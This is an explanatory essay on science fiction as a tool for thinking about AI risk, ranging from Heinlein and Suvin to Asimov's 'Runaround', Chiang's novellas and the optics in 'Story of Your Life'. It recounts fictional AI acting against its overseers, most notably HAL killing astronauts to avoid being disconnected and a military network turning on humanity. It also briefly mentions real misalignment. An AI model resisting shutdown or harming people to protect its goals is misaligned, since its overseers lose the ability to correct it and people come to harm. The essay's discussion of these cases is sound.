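# Science fiction as a way of thinking about AI risk and society

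## What is science fiction, and how did intelligent machines enter it?

Science fiction is fiction whose plot depends on an invented difference from the known world, which the story treats as something that can be explained. The difference may be a machine, a drug, a form of government or a visitor from another planet. Artificial minds are one of its oldest subjects, and writers described them long before engineers could build anything like them. Many people still picture artificial intelligence (AI) as a superhuman intelligence with a body. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* project, run with a Cambridge research centre, traces that picture to hundreds of years of stories about humans and machines.

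Science fiction stories were written long before the genre had that name. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Definitions of SF*, in 1926 the American magazine editor Hugo Gernsback was promoting "scientifiction", by which he meant romance mixed with scientific fact and "prophetic vision", and "science fiction" came into general use only in the 1930s. Critics also use a wider label, speculative fiction, for stories set in any sort of imagined conditions, including utopias (ideal societies) and dystopias (nightmarish ones).

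### Two definitions

In his 1947 essay *On the Writing of Speculative Fiction*, the novelist Robert Heinlein defined science fiction by five conditions a story must meet. The psychologists Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, have since adopted his list for an experiment with a film about a robot.

1. Something in the story's world differs from the here and now, if only an invention that a character makes along the way.
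2. The story could not do without that difference.
3. The plot turns on a human problem.
4. The new conditions create the problem, or at least shape it decisively.
5. Nothing in the story contradicts an established fact. An author who discards an accepted theory has to supply a plausible replacement that explains the known facts equally well.

Much of what magazines sold as science fiction fails this test. Heinlein excluded adventures on other planets that could as easily have happened on Fifth Avenue with different costumes. He also excluded essays presented as stories, such as Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, an 1888 novel about a socialist Boston in the year 2000, and one of his own pieces. He was strict about facts. Rockets must not bank in empty space as aeroplanes do in air, and an author who wants humanity to descend from Martians must explain why people so closely resemble apes.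 One premise that passes is a visiting species that can read minds, which raises the question of whether a court may hear such a being as a witness in a murder trial. Heinlein admitted that he had broken every one of these rules.

Darko Suvin, a Yugoslav-born literary scholar, defined science fiction partly by its effect on the reader. In *Estrangement and Cognition*, an essay that grew out of a 1968 lecture and appeared in its settled form in 1979, he called it the literature of cognitive estrangement. Suvin took the idea of estrangement, in which the audience recognises a subject and yet finds it unfamiliar, from the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky and the German playwright Bertolt Brecht. Brecht's model was Galileo watching a chandelier swing. The motion surprised Galileo, as if he had not expected it, and so he could look for its rule. That search is the cognitive part. Cognitive estrangement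 therefore makes the familiar world look strange in a way that invites reasoning about it. Suvin called the new thing from which a story's world follows the novum. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Novum* lists time travel, an invasion from space and a hyperintelligent AI among its examples. Parrinder's *Revisiting Suvin's Poetics of Science Fiction* quotes a fuller definition, in which Suvin added that the novum must dominate the narrative and have "cognitive logic" behind it.

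This definition excludes realist novels, which lack estrangement, and myths and fairy tales, which have estrangement but lack cognition. The teller of a flying carpet story doesn't explain how a carpet could fly while gravity holds, but posits another world where some carpets do. Suvin dismissed space adventures built on a hero, a princess and a monster as fairy tales with astronauts.

Heinlein and Suvin both reject stories about flying carpets and adventure stories merely moved to a new setting, but they disagree about utopias like Bellamy's. Suvin includes utopias in the genre, which he traces back through Jonathan Swift and Thomas More to the Greek satirist Lucian. Heinlein excludes any tour of a better society that isn't driven by a human problem. He also checks a story against known facts, whereas Suvin looks for a scientific way of reasoning, using "science" in the broad sense of the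 German *Wissenschaft*, which includes history and the social sciences.

Definitions of science fiction differ on whether to allow faster-than-light travel. Heinlein would allow it only with an elaborate explanation. The American writer Ted Chiang, who wrote "Story of Your Life", is less strict. In the interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), he says that such travel is impossible, but that a story containing it is still science fiction if its characters can work out the principles of their universe and build on them. His position is close to Suvin's, and it is more useful than Heinlein's for stories about thinking machines, because most of the people who wrote them had no established facts about such machines to respect.

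Neither definition is generally accepted. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counters Suvin with the critic John Clute's argument that much science fiction makes incredible things feel familiar, the opposite of estrangement. In a 2014 postscript, Suvin called his own early account naively formalist and said that nobody can settle what counts as cognition without first stating whose values are involved. The encyclopedia's editors doubt that anyone will ever produce a workable definition, though they see wide agreement about what is central to the genre and disagreement mostly about its fringes.

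### Neither forecast nor magic

People still associate science fiction with prophecy, as Gernsback did, but many of its writers have resisted the idea. Ursula K. Le Guin made the best-known protest in her introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her novel about a planet of androgynous people. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote. She compared extending a present trend to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people, where the outcome is nearly always cancer. She offered her novel as a thought experiment, and gave as another example the supposition that a young doctor makes a human being in his laboratory. The aim of working out what follows from such a premise is to describe the present world.

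That is too sweeping as a description of the whole field. Suvin also declined to tie the genre to technological forecasting, but he acknowledged that Jules Verne and the American magazines of the 1920s and 1930s had engaged in it. Heinlein's own recipe begins by extrapolating from accepted science, but in his sample premises he considers how people would cope with a new condition without claiming that it will arrive.

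Science fiction is harder to separate from fantasy, because both describe impossible things. In *The Distinction Between Imaginary Science and Magic*, Chiang compares two stories about turning lead into gold. In the first, factories make gold by the ton, and it becomes cheap enough to use for fishing sinkers and dentists' X-ray aprons. In the second, a few people with an inborn gift make small amounts after years of practice, and the effort exhausts them. Chiang calls the first story science fiction and the second fantasy, although neither process is practical. A scientific effect works for anybody, and works just as well when driven by a water wheel, whereas a spell needs a person to cast it. He writes, "Magic is evidence that the universe knows that you're a person." He therefore counts *Star Wars* as fantasy in an important respect, because the Force favours special individuals and responds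 to their intentions. He concedes that the distinction oversimplifies, but it does explain why science fiction took shape when it did. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventions spread too slowly for anyone to watch one remake society, so stories about that made little sense.

### From golden handmaids to an operating system

Artificial servants appear in one of the earliest works of European literature. In Book 18 of Homer's *Iliad*, the lame smith-god Hephaestus is making twenty tripods with golden wheels, which will roll to the gods' assemblies and back by themselves. Golden handmaids help him walk. They look like living girls, have reason, voice and strength, and obey him, but Homer gives no hint of what they might want. By Chiang's test this is magic, since the handmaids come from a god's workshop. Still, the wish behind many later stories is already present, for a servant who is clever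 enough to be useful and never needs persuading.

Mary Shelley took up that omission in *Frankenstein*, published in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, a student, gives life to a creature and runs from it the same night. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall, meets with horror wherever it shows itself, and starts killing the people Victor loves. Shelley asks what a maker owes to the thing he has made. The novelist and critic Brian Aldiss considered her book the start of science fiction, a genre he thought grew out of Gothic romance and the industrial and scientific revolution. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction judges his argument influential.

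In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), the machine is a worldwide system rather than a creature. People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies their food, air and music and lets them talk to each other through a screen. They come to worship it. Nobody understands the whole of it any longer, so when it begins to fail, and its repair system fails too, they can only complain and wait. They die because they have forgotten how to live without the Machine, not because it is hostile to them.

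The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which premiered in January 1921. Čapek's brother Josef coined it from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or servitude, according to a guide to the play, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In the play, an island factory uses a secret formula to make artificial workers in enormous numbers. Human beings stop working and then stop having children. The robots, some of which a company scientist has altered to be more like people, rise up and kill everyone except one builder who still works with his hands. Robot fiction therefore raised questions about labour from the start, including what happens to everyone else when owners manufacture a working class.

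Čapek was writing soon after the mechanised slaughter of the First World War. "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," he told a London magazine (quoted in Jordan, *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*). His robots were made of artificial flesh, and he complained in *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996, reprinted long after his death) that the public had given them metal limbs and cogwheels. He also said that people interested him much more than robots did.

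Isaac Asimov, an American writer trained in chemistry, was tired of stories about machines that turned on their makers, and asked whether rules could prevent such revolts. His 1942 story "Runaround" sets out three laws in order of priority. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. The laws' flaws gave Asimov his plots, but readers have often mistaken the laws for a proposal. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Kanta Dihal finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them, because they are a device for producing plots.

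In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew, though nobody ordered it to. Stanley Kubrick's film leaves the reason largely to the viewer, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, the cause is an order that conflicts with HAL's design. Its designers built it to handle information without distortion or concealment, but its superiors told it to conceal the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL cannot do both and begins to make errors. When the astronauts move to disconnect it, it kills to defend itself and the mission.

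In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the American military hands its defences to a computer network, which comes to see all human beings as a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines. Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) has no violence. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his computer's operating system, and then learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. Jonze leaves open what her affection amounts to. Chiang, in his conversation with Crockett, firmly maintains that real AI systems have no preferences, just as a chisel has none even if a woodworker grows fond of it. Others disagree. The man's attachment is real in either case, and many people now have some experience of such attachment.

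### The machines that exist now

As of late 2026, AI systems hold fluent conversations, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People use them routinely at work, school and home.

Most of the AI systems that people talk to are large language models, which are trained to predict text and then trained further to act as assistants or as agents, programs that take actions as well as answer. In the first and largest stage, called pretraining, developers feed the model a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. At each point the model estimates which word or fragment comes next, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make the right continuation a little more probable. Much of what the model can do comes from pretraining, and the text includes many stories about robots. In later stages, developers reward the kinds of answers and actions they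 want.

AI risk means the possible harms of AI, from present ones such as bias and job loss to the loss of human control. Misalignment is a narrower term for an AI system acting on aims or habits that its developers did not intend. An early and crude case is the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages in 2016. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon cites it in the University of Cambridge's account as an example of AI learning human prejudices. Asimov could put a law into a robot's brain by writing a sentence, but a language model has to learn from training to follow the rules its developer writes, and it may learn something other than what the developer meant.

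Chiang doubts that misalignment is a new problem. He told Crockett that large corporations behave much worse than most of their employees, and that nobody thinks better mathematics would fix this. He asks his listeners to imagine an AI that does exactly what its owner, ExxonMobil, tells it to do. The example shows that a perfectly obedient AI could still do a great deal of harm. Misalignment is still a meaningful idea, though, because an AI that ignores its owner's wishes would be a separate danger.

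## How can an invented story be a way of thinking?

People reason with invented cases all the time. Someone who thinks "if I had bought a house five years ago, I could have got a mortgage" changes one past event and works out what would have followed. In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) treat this habit as the common root of science fiction and philosophical argument. They note that people stay close to the facts in daily life, and hardly anyone wonders what would have happened if the plane had fallen up. Science fiction writers change bigger things and work out more of the consequences.

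To think through a story, a writer changes one condition, holds the rest of the world fixed, follows the consequences through characters and institutions, and then directs the reader's attention back to the present. Le Guin does this in her novelette "The Matter of Seggri", which *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) discusses at length. On the planet Seggri there are sixteen women for every man. Otherwise its people are much like those on Earth. The men live in castles and train for sports and combat, and the champions go on to work in "pleasure houses", where women pay them for sex. The women run everything else. When a visitor asks why an intelligent man may not study at a college, he is told that learning weakens a man's sense of honour and leaves him impotent. Readers know that this is nonsense and that men once said much the same about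 women.

Holding the rest fixed is hard, because a different sex ratio would also alter marriage, work and war. In practice, the writer allows only those further changes that follow from the original one. If anything could be different on Seggri, readers could learn nothing about excuses on Earth from the excuses the women make there.

### What a story adds, and what it hides

Philosophers use a much shorter kind of story, the thought experiment, which is an imagined case built to test a principle. In a famous one, a woman is connected without her consent to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless she stays in a hospital bed for nine months. The question is whether she must stay. The story leaves out details that don't affect the answer, such as the violinist's name. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whom Borstner and Todorović quote, says that a thought experiment sets out "all and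 only the features considered relevant". Chiang finds such cases too abstract for many people to engage with. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, he says science fiction offers a way to "dramatize thought experiments".

Drama adds motive to a thought experiment. In the trolley problem, a driver can let a runaway vehicle kill five people or steer it towards one. De Smedt and De Cruz compare this with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which enemy ships find a fleet of human refugees every 33 minutes. The leaders suspect that a liner with 1,345 passengers is giving away the fleet's position, and they destroy it. The pursuit stops, and almost 48,000 people survive. As in the trolley problem, the leaders weigh fewer lives against more, but they act on a suspicion and don't know whether the passengers are still aboard. Afterwards,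 the president keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk.

A story can also cover a long stretch of time and include side effects that nobody thought to ask about. In Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War*, soldiers spend a few months travelling to battle while centuries pass on Earth. They come home to unfamiliar food prices, sexual customs and language, details that a philosopher testing a principle about just wars would have no reason to mention.

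However, the author also chooses the outcome. The pursuit of the refugee fleet ends because a scriptwriter decided that it should. If the enemy had turned up again 33 minutes later, the characters' decision, made for the same reasons, would look like a pointless massacre. Unlike a laboratory experiment, a plot can't prove its author wrong. Chiang told Onyebuchi, in *Ted Chiang Uses Science to Illuminate the Human Condition*, that he doesn't start drafting until he knows the ending. Philosophers also set up their cases to produce the result they want, but those cases are only a few lines long, so the setup is easier to spot.

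Inventing a story can teach the writer something. In *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, Uckelman (2024) argues that philosophers should look at the process of writing fiction as well as the finished work. Someone writing a story about a robot has to decide who pays for it and who repairs it, details that an abstract argument can omit.

### A robot caught between two rules

In *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) supposes that engineers can build his three laws into a robot's brain. He sends two engineers, Powell and Donovan, to a mining station on Mercury with a robot called Speedy. The equipment that protects the station from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later the robot has not returned, and its positions on the map form a rough circle around the pool.

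Powell works out the reason. As written, the laws are ranked, with human safety first and self-protection last. Inside the robot, each law is a "potential", a push whose strength can vary. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its makers strengthened its push to protect itself. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order casually, so the push to obey was weak. Near the pool, volcanic carbon monoxide threatens Speedy's iron body, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer.

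Let P be the strength of the order, which is the same at any distance, and let S(r) be the strength of self-protection at a distance of r miles from the pool. Asimov gives no figures, but suppose that S is 12 at the edge of the pool and falls evenly to zero three miles out:

S(r) = 12 − 4r

If the order has a strength of 4, it equals self-protection when 12 − 4r = 4, which is at two miles. Speedy moves in from further out, where the order is stronger, and backs away from closer in, where self-protection is stronger, so the robot stays on a circle two miles from the pool. This balance explains the distance but not why Speedy keeps running round instead of standing still, which Asimov doesn't really explain. An order with a strength of 13 would have beaten self-protection at every distance and sent the robot to the pool.

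The engineers first try to stop Speedy's circling by making the danger worse. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy retreats, but returns to the circle when the gas drifts away, because the gas moved the point of balance for only a few minutes. Powell then walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive without help. The law about human safety is strong enough to override the other two, and Speedy leaves the circle and carries him to the shade. Afterwards Donovan sends it for selenium "at all cost", and it returns in 42 minutes. He also sends it to a different pool, so the firm order is not the only change.

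If Speedy's rules had been strictly ranked, he would have walked into the gas. When rules are weighted instead, a lower rule can balance a higher one if somebody has strengthened the lower one and somebody else has applied the higher one weakly. Both decisions were reasonable, since it makes sense to protect an expensive machine and to give a routine order in a routine voice. The trouble came from combining them in a place that the robot's makers had not considered. It didn't look like a revolt or a breakdown, because Speedy was busy the whole time. For any system that trades off several aims, such as being helpful and being cautious, we can likewise ask where the aims balance and whether its designers want it to stop there.

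Another, simpler mistake in the story is that Donovan never told Speedy that two lives depended on the selenium. If he had, the law about human safety would presumably have applied from the start.

### Minds that need years of care

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Chiang (2010) imagines software that learns as slowly as a child does, but keeps the software business much as it was. A company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world called Data Earth. They start with almost no knowledge but can learn, and the company plans to sell them to customers who will teach them. Ana Alvarado, who used to work in a zoo, trains the first ones, and Derek Brooks, an animator, designs their bodies.

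The company wants to train a product that people will enjoy, so it selects for a temperament that won't frustrate customers as much as for intelligence. When Ana notices a digient that seems especially resentful, she flags it, and the developers leave its genome out of the next generation. A few days before the launch, a digient bumps into a toy bridge and swears, using a word it learned from a trainer. One of the founders has the staff reset every digient to its state three days earlier. The reset also erases their memory of first rolling down a hill, a loss Chiang reports in a single sentence. Resetting them is ordinary practice for a software firm, like restoring a file from a backup, but anyone who thinks the digients have lives of their own will see that the company has erased part of those lives to protect a launch date.

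Blue Gamma makes its money by selling food for the digients, so it needs its customers to stay interested. A hundred thousand people buy digients in the first year and keep them running. Then the novelty wears off. According to SuperSummary's study guide, many owners find the care too time-consuming and suspend their digients or send them to shelters, and eventually the company closes. Ana takes in Jax, and Derek takes in Marco and Polo. Data Earth goes out of date, and moving the digients to a newer platform costs more than their few remaining guardians can easily raise.

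Ana tries to interest another firm in Jax's potential and fails. Chiang writes that raising Jax has taught her that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", meaning that the common sense gained from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to acquire. The novella contrasts a mind that needs decades of care with companies that last a few years, so things can go badly without a villain. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, thinks "The Lifecycle of Software Products" would have worked just as well as a title.

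It is harder to say what anyone owes the digients. Gordon observes in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine* that they are literally a company's products but also individual personalities. If they can suffer, an owner who switches one off out of boredom may be wronging it, and so may a firm that copies it for sale. Marco and Polo want to become corporations to gain legal rights. Chiang explained to Onyebuchi that attempts to have chimpanzees recognised as legal persons had all failed, whereas corporations already have many of the rights of human beings. He added that nobody has any idea how to make conscious software, and that this is a good thing because people would certainly inflict enormous suffering on it.

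The digients in Chiang's novella have feelings because he wrote them that way, but people disagree about whether real AI systems do. The novella therefore can't help anyone find out whether a particular chatbot is conscious. It is more useful for thinking about what would happen to artificial beings with feelings, if they ever exist, when the only institution responsible for them runs out of money.

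### Description without prediction

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), Yu scores stories by how closely they match the way AI developed, and Chiang's novella comes first. Yu gives it high marks for its picture of the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI, but lower marks for the training method. Developers took a shortcut that Ana never considers, pretraining their systems on the written record of other people's experience instead of raising each one to acquire its own.

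Whether this counts against the novella depends on its purpose. Yu agrees with Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts, but still ranks the predictions out of curiosity.

Le Guin, who denied being a prophet, took the term "thought experiment" from physicists and pointed out that Schrödinger's most famous one shows that nobody can predict the future at the quantum level. She wrote that a novelist's business is lying, which means inventing people and events in great detail and then declaring the result to be the truth. In her account, the future is a metaphor, like space travel or an alien biology. She made the people in her novel androgynous because she thought that human beings, seen at certain odd moments, already are. Readers know that a novel is nonsense, but they believe every word while they are reading. Afterwards they may be slightly different, as if they had met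 someone new, and find it hard to say what they have learned.

On this reading, the digients illustrate how companies already treat things that people have come to love, and they would do so just as well if nobody ever built one. But if the machines are only metaphors, the story can't be wrong about machines, and it can't serve as a warning about them either. Many stories about AI seem to fall between metaphor and forecast. They support conditional claims, such as the claim that if people build minds that need long care, ordinary business failure becomes a moral problem. This doesn't predict that anyone will build such minds, but it can still be true or false.

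### Knowledge, or only hypotheses?

Philosophers disagree about whether a reader can learn such a thing from a story. Some learning from fiction is uncontroversial. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Hilary Mantel's Tudor novels. A reader may reasonably conclude from them that Anne Boleyn stood trial for treason, since historical novelists usually keep to the major events. The reader has much less reason to conclude that she was as malign as Mantel makes her. Stories about future machines have no historical record to follow, so readers must learn from them in some other way, if at all.

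The philosopher David Davies holds that readers test a novel's general claims as they read. Vidmar's *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* presents this as a reply to sceptics, who say that a novel contains neither evidence nor argument for such claims, so the reader comes away with at best a hypothesis that still has to be tested against the world. On Davies's account, readers follow a story by building a mental model out of what they already know about people, including much that they have never put into words. If a character behaves in a way that people don't, readers have trouble fitting the behaviour into the model. The test therefore depends on the reader being reliable, not the author. Le Guin's "The Matter of Seggri" fits this account well, because readers supply from their own experience the crucial fact that education does men no harm.

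Vidmar thinks the comparison with thought experiments suits science fiction better than realist novels, because science fiction readers must imagine something they know to be untrue. She also argues that a hypothesis suggested by a story can be valuable in its own right. That seems especially true of new technology, because people can't look for a danger until somebody has thought of it.

De Smedt and De Cruz go further and claim that stories can be better than thought experiments. Part of their evidence is a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who gave professional philosophers several versions of the trolley problem and found that their verdicts depended on the order of the versions. De Smedt and De Cruz take this to mean that moral judgement relies on context, and that bare scenarios supply too little of it. Fiction supplies more context and engages the reader's sympathy.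 Readers of fiction also don't have to reach an immediate verdict. In another experiment that De Smedt and De Cruz cite, people who had read fiction were more comfortable with uncertainty than people who had read non-fiction.

Borstner and Todorović start from much the same research and reach the opposite conclusion. If irrelevant details can sway experts in a scenario a few lines long, a novel full of such details should sway readers far more. Novelists add back the details that scientists remove to isolate what they want to study. One of the narrators of "The Matter of Seggri" is a man who suffers abuse and rape before he escapes. Readers who pity him condemn the society more strongly, but the case against the society's excuses was just as good before they read his story. The order effects don't settle the disagreement, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the sequence of short scenarios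 and did not compare them with full stories.

The best evidence for the sceptics is another piece by Le Guin, "A Modest Proposal: Vegempathy", which satirises vegetarians and vegans by describing vegetables torn from the earth, dropped into boiling water and chewed alive. She implies that if plants suffer too, there is no point in sparing animals. Borstner and Todorović answer that farm animals eat a great many plants, so anyone who pitied plants would do best to eat them directly. The satire is as vivid as "The Matter of Seggri" but its argument is bad, so readers can't judge the argument in either piece by how persuasive it feels.

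They suggest taking the thought experiment out of the story and judging it on its own. But a reader who can tell which details to keep has already understood the point, as one of their reviewers objected, and they concede that the problem is serious. Le Guin would have refused to do this at all, since she said she wrote the novel because she could not put its meaning any other way. Currie and colleagues add that moral persuasion outside fiction is full of rhetoric too, and that a reader can at least put a novel down and think.

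How much a story can establish depends on the kind of claim. Readers can work out the lesson of "Runaround" for themselves. If one push stays constant and an opposing push grows from nothing to something stronger as the robot approaches, the two must be equal at some distance. This is knowledge, although a sceptic may fairly say that the algebra proves it and the story only makes it memorable. The claim that most owners would tire of their digients is a plausible hypothesis about people and markets, but only evidence from outside the novella can confirm it.

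The 1964 film *Fail Safe*, which Currie and colleagues discuss, shows how easily the two kinds of claim are confused. Its makers worked out how American bombers might attack the Soviet Union by accident despite the controls meant to stop them. If they had described those controls accurately, viewers would have had some reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had thought. By most accounts the filmmakers got the procedures wrong, but the film could still prompt someone to check the real ones.

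## What do "Story of Your Life" and "Arrival" ask the audience to think through?

Chiang's "Story of Your Life" and *Arrival*, Denis Villeneuve's 2016 film of it, are about how far a human mind can understand a very different one, and what someone would do if she knew how her life would turn out. The novella has no AI in it. Its plot depends partly on a seventeenth-century law of optics, which a reader can check, just as a viewer could look up the military procedures in *Fail Safe*. It also depends on a language that changes its speaker's memory, which nobody can check.

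### A linguist and her daughter

In *Story of Your Life*, Chiang (1998) tells two stories in alternating passages. In the first, alien ships go into orbit and 112 large mirrors, nicknamed looking glasses, appear around the world. Each works as a two-way video link to the aliens. Gary Donnelly, a physicist, calls the aliens heptapods because they have seven limbs. They also have seven eyes in a ring, so they never need to turn round. An army colonel plays a tape of their speech to a linguist, Louise Banks, who tells him that nobody can learn an unknown language from recordings, so somebody will have to talk to them.

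Chiang studied linguistics for five years before writing the story, according to MPR News' *'Arrival' author's approach to science fiction?* (2016). He shows Louise's method in detail. She points at herself and says "human", then points at a heptapod, records the fluttering noise it makes and plays the noise back to see whether the heptapod agrees. Gary eats an apple and then bread so that the heptapods will act out eating and name it. Louise builds a vocabulary for their speech, which she calls Heptapod A.

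The heptapods' writing, Heptapod B, doesn't represent speech. Louise compares it to the circle with a diagonal bar that means "not allowed", which people understand without turning it into particular words. Heptapod B works like that sign but has a complete grammar. A heptapod joins all the symbols of a sentence into one large figure, and may turn a symbol on its side or change the curve of a stroke to alter the meaning. Louise watches a recording of a heptapod writing a sentence about its planet and stops it after the first stroke. That one stroke ends up as part of the symbol for oxygen, a comparison of two moons and the symbol for ocean, so the heptapod must have known the whole sentence before it began to write.

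In the second storyline, Louise talks to her daughter, whom she never names, about the daughter's life. The daughter dies in a climbing accident at 25. Most of what Louise describes is ordinary. When the girl is three, she refuses to go to bed, and when she is thirteen, she wants her mother to walk some way behind her at the mall. Gary turns out to be the girl's father, and he and Louise later divorce.

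The two storylines come together as Louise becomes fluent in Heptapod B. She starts sentences without planning them, and her first strokes fit the rest. Her thoughts come as figures that she takes in all at once. Then she begins to remember years that haven't happened yet, and these memories eventually cover five decades and end with her death. The heptapods leave without giving a reason. Their parting gift describes superconducting materials that researchers in Japan have just discovered for themselves.

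### Remembering in the future tense

Chiang tells the story of the aliens in the past tense and most of the daughter's life in the future tense. He frames both with a short present-tense scene, set on the night Louise and Gary decide to have a child. The oddest sentences combine tenses, as in "I remember a conversation we'll have when you're in your junior year". At first a reader may think this is a mannerism and that Louise is a bereaved mother looking back. By the end, these sentences seem to be literal descriptions of what she remembers.

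The daughter's scenes are also out of order. Louise identifies her body within the first few pages, and in the scenes that follow the girl is five, sixteen, nearly grown up and then six. In one of the last scenes she is a day old, and Louise thinks she could pick her out from any number of babies, in the same words she used at the morgue. So readers know the ending almost from the start and keep reading anyway. Chiang gives them a reason to in the scene where Louise reads "Goldilocks" aloud and puts brussels sprouts in the porridge. Her daughter protests that the story doesn't go like that. Louise asks why she needs to hear it if she already knows it, and the girl answers that she wants to hear it.

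The heptapods in "Story of Your Life" know what everybody is going to say, but the conversation still has to take place. Chiang borrows the idea of a performative utterance, words that do something when a person speaks them, from the philosophy of language. Everyone at a wedding knows what the minister will say, but the couple aren't married until the minister says it.

### The quickest way into the water

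The physicists make little progress until the heptapods respond to Fermat's principle of least time, which is that light takes the fastest path between two points. Gary explains it to Louise using the example of a ray of light passing from air into water.

Suppose a lamp hangs 1 metre above the surface of a pool, and a camera sits 1 metre below the surface and 1 metre to the side. Light needs 1.33 times as long to cross a metre of water as a metre of air, and physicists call that number the refractive index of water. If the light enters the water x metres along from the lamp, its travel time is proportional to the "optical path", the distance in air plus 1.33 times the distance in water:

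L(x) = √(1 + x²) + 1.33 √(1 + (1 − x)²)

| Crossing point, x (m) | Distance in air (m) | Distance in water (m) | Optical path, L (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.077 | 1.166 | 2.628 |
| 0.50 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 2.605 |
| 0.588 | 1.160 | 1.082 | 2.599 |
| 0.70 | 1.221 | 1.044 | 2.609 |

The straight line is the shortest route and crosses at 0.50 metres, but the light crosses at about 0.59 metres. That route is about 5.5 millimetres longer, but less of it lies in water, so the light arrives about 0.02 billionths of a second sooner on a journey of 8.7 billionths.

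The same result follows from cause and effect. Light slows down when it enters the water, and this makes it change direction. If θ₁ is the ray's angle from the vertical in air and θ₂ is its angle in water, then

sin θ₁ = 1.33 sin θ₂

This is Snell's law. It concerns only what happens at the surface and makes no mention of a destination. For the quickest route the angles are about 30.5 and 22.4 degrees, which satisfy it. They have to, because at the lowest point of L a tiny shift in x makes almost no difference. Setting the slope of L to zero gives

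x / √(1 + x²) = 1.33 (1 − x) / √(1 + (1 − x)²)

and the two fractions are the sines of the two angles. So Snell's law and the principle of least time are the same law in different forms.

As Gary tells Louise, physicists can restate almost every physical law in this way. In mechanics the relevant quantity is usually the "action", which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the whole motion. A student can work out a ball's flight from the force on it at each moment, or by comparing the action of its whole path with the action of other possible paths. The heptapods find action simple and velocity difficult. Gary also warns that "least" is misleading, because light sometimes takes the slowest path. More exactly, light takes a path when neighbouring paths would take it almost the same time.

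### Does light know where it is going?

Louise is uneasy about Fermat's principle because, to pick the quickest path, light would apparently have to know where it was going before it set off. Gary agrees that the law sounds as if light had a purpose, though he says he is speaking figuratively.

It was a puzzle in the seventeenth century, when Newton thought light was a stream of particles. The University of Virginia's *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* raises the question of how a particle could work out the shortest time from one point to another. Treating light as a wave, as Christiaan Huygens did, solved the puzzle, because a wave spreads out and reaches the camera by every route. MIT's *Fermat's principle of least time* shows that waves that have travelled close to the quickest route arrive nearly in step and reinforce one another, while the rest arrive out of step and cancel.

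In the pool, moving the crossing point a tenth of a millimetre from the quickest one changes the optical path by about a sixtieth of a wavelength of green light, so the two waves arrive almost in phase. Moving it the same distance from the straight-line crossing at 0.50 metres changes the path by nearly thirty wavelengths, so waves from that region arrive in every phase and add up to almost nothing. The physicist Richard Feynman, quoted in Nautilus, asked whether light smells the neighbouring paths and checks them against each other. He answered that in a way it does; comparing paths like this is still different from looking ahead.

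*'Story Of Your Life' Is Not A Time-Travel Story*, an essay by the writer Gwern, quotes the physicist Chad Orzel on Fermat's principle, which gives the path from A to B for light that happens to reach B. Orzel points out that whoever does the calculation chooses B. A lamp at A shines in all directions, and most of its light never reaches a camera placed at B. Orzel thinks this weakens the story's premise a little, since nothing in the principle makes a particular ending inevitable.

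He is right about the physics. Chiang explained in his notes to the story that he left out the quantum mechanics behind the principle because he preferred the classical version as a metaphor. The physics does support the idea that two accurate descriptions of the same event can feel completely different to the person using them, one as a chain of causes and the other as a plan.

### What a language can do to its speaker

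The other half of the premise is linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. It is often called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, a language determines what its speakers can think or perceive. The weak form is that a language makes some distinctions easier or more habitual than others.

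Researchers have found evidence for the weak form. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and in one experiment Russian speakers were slightly quicker to tell two blues apart when the shades had different names. English speakers showed no such advantage. Speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre, an Australian language, commonly use compass directions where English speakers would say left and right. When psychologists asked them to put pictures of a person ageing in order, they tended to lay them out from east to west, whichever way they were facing. English speakers laid them out from left to right, the direction in which they read. Each group can learn the other's arrangement. These are differences in habit, though it is hard to separate the effect of a language from that of the culture around it.

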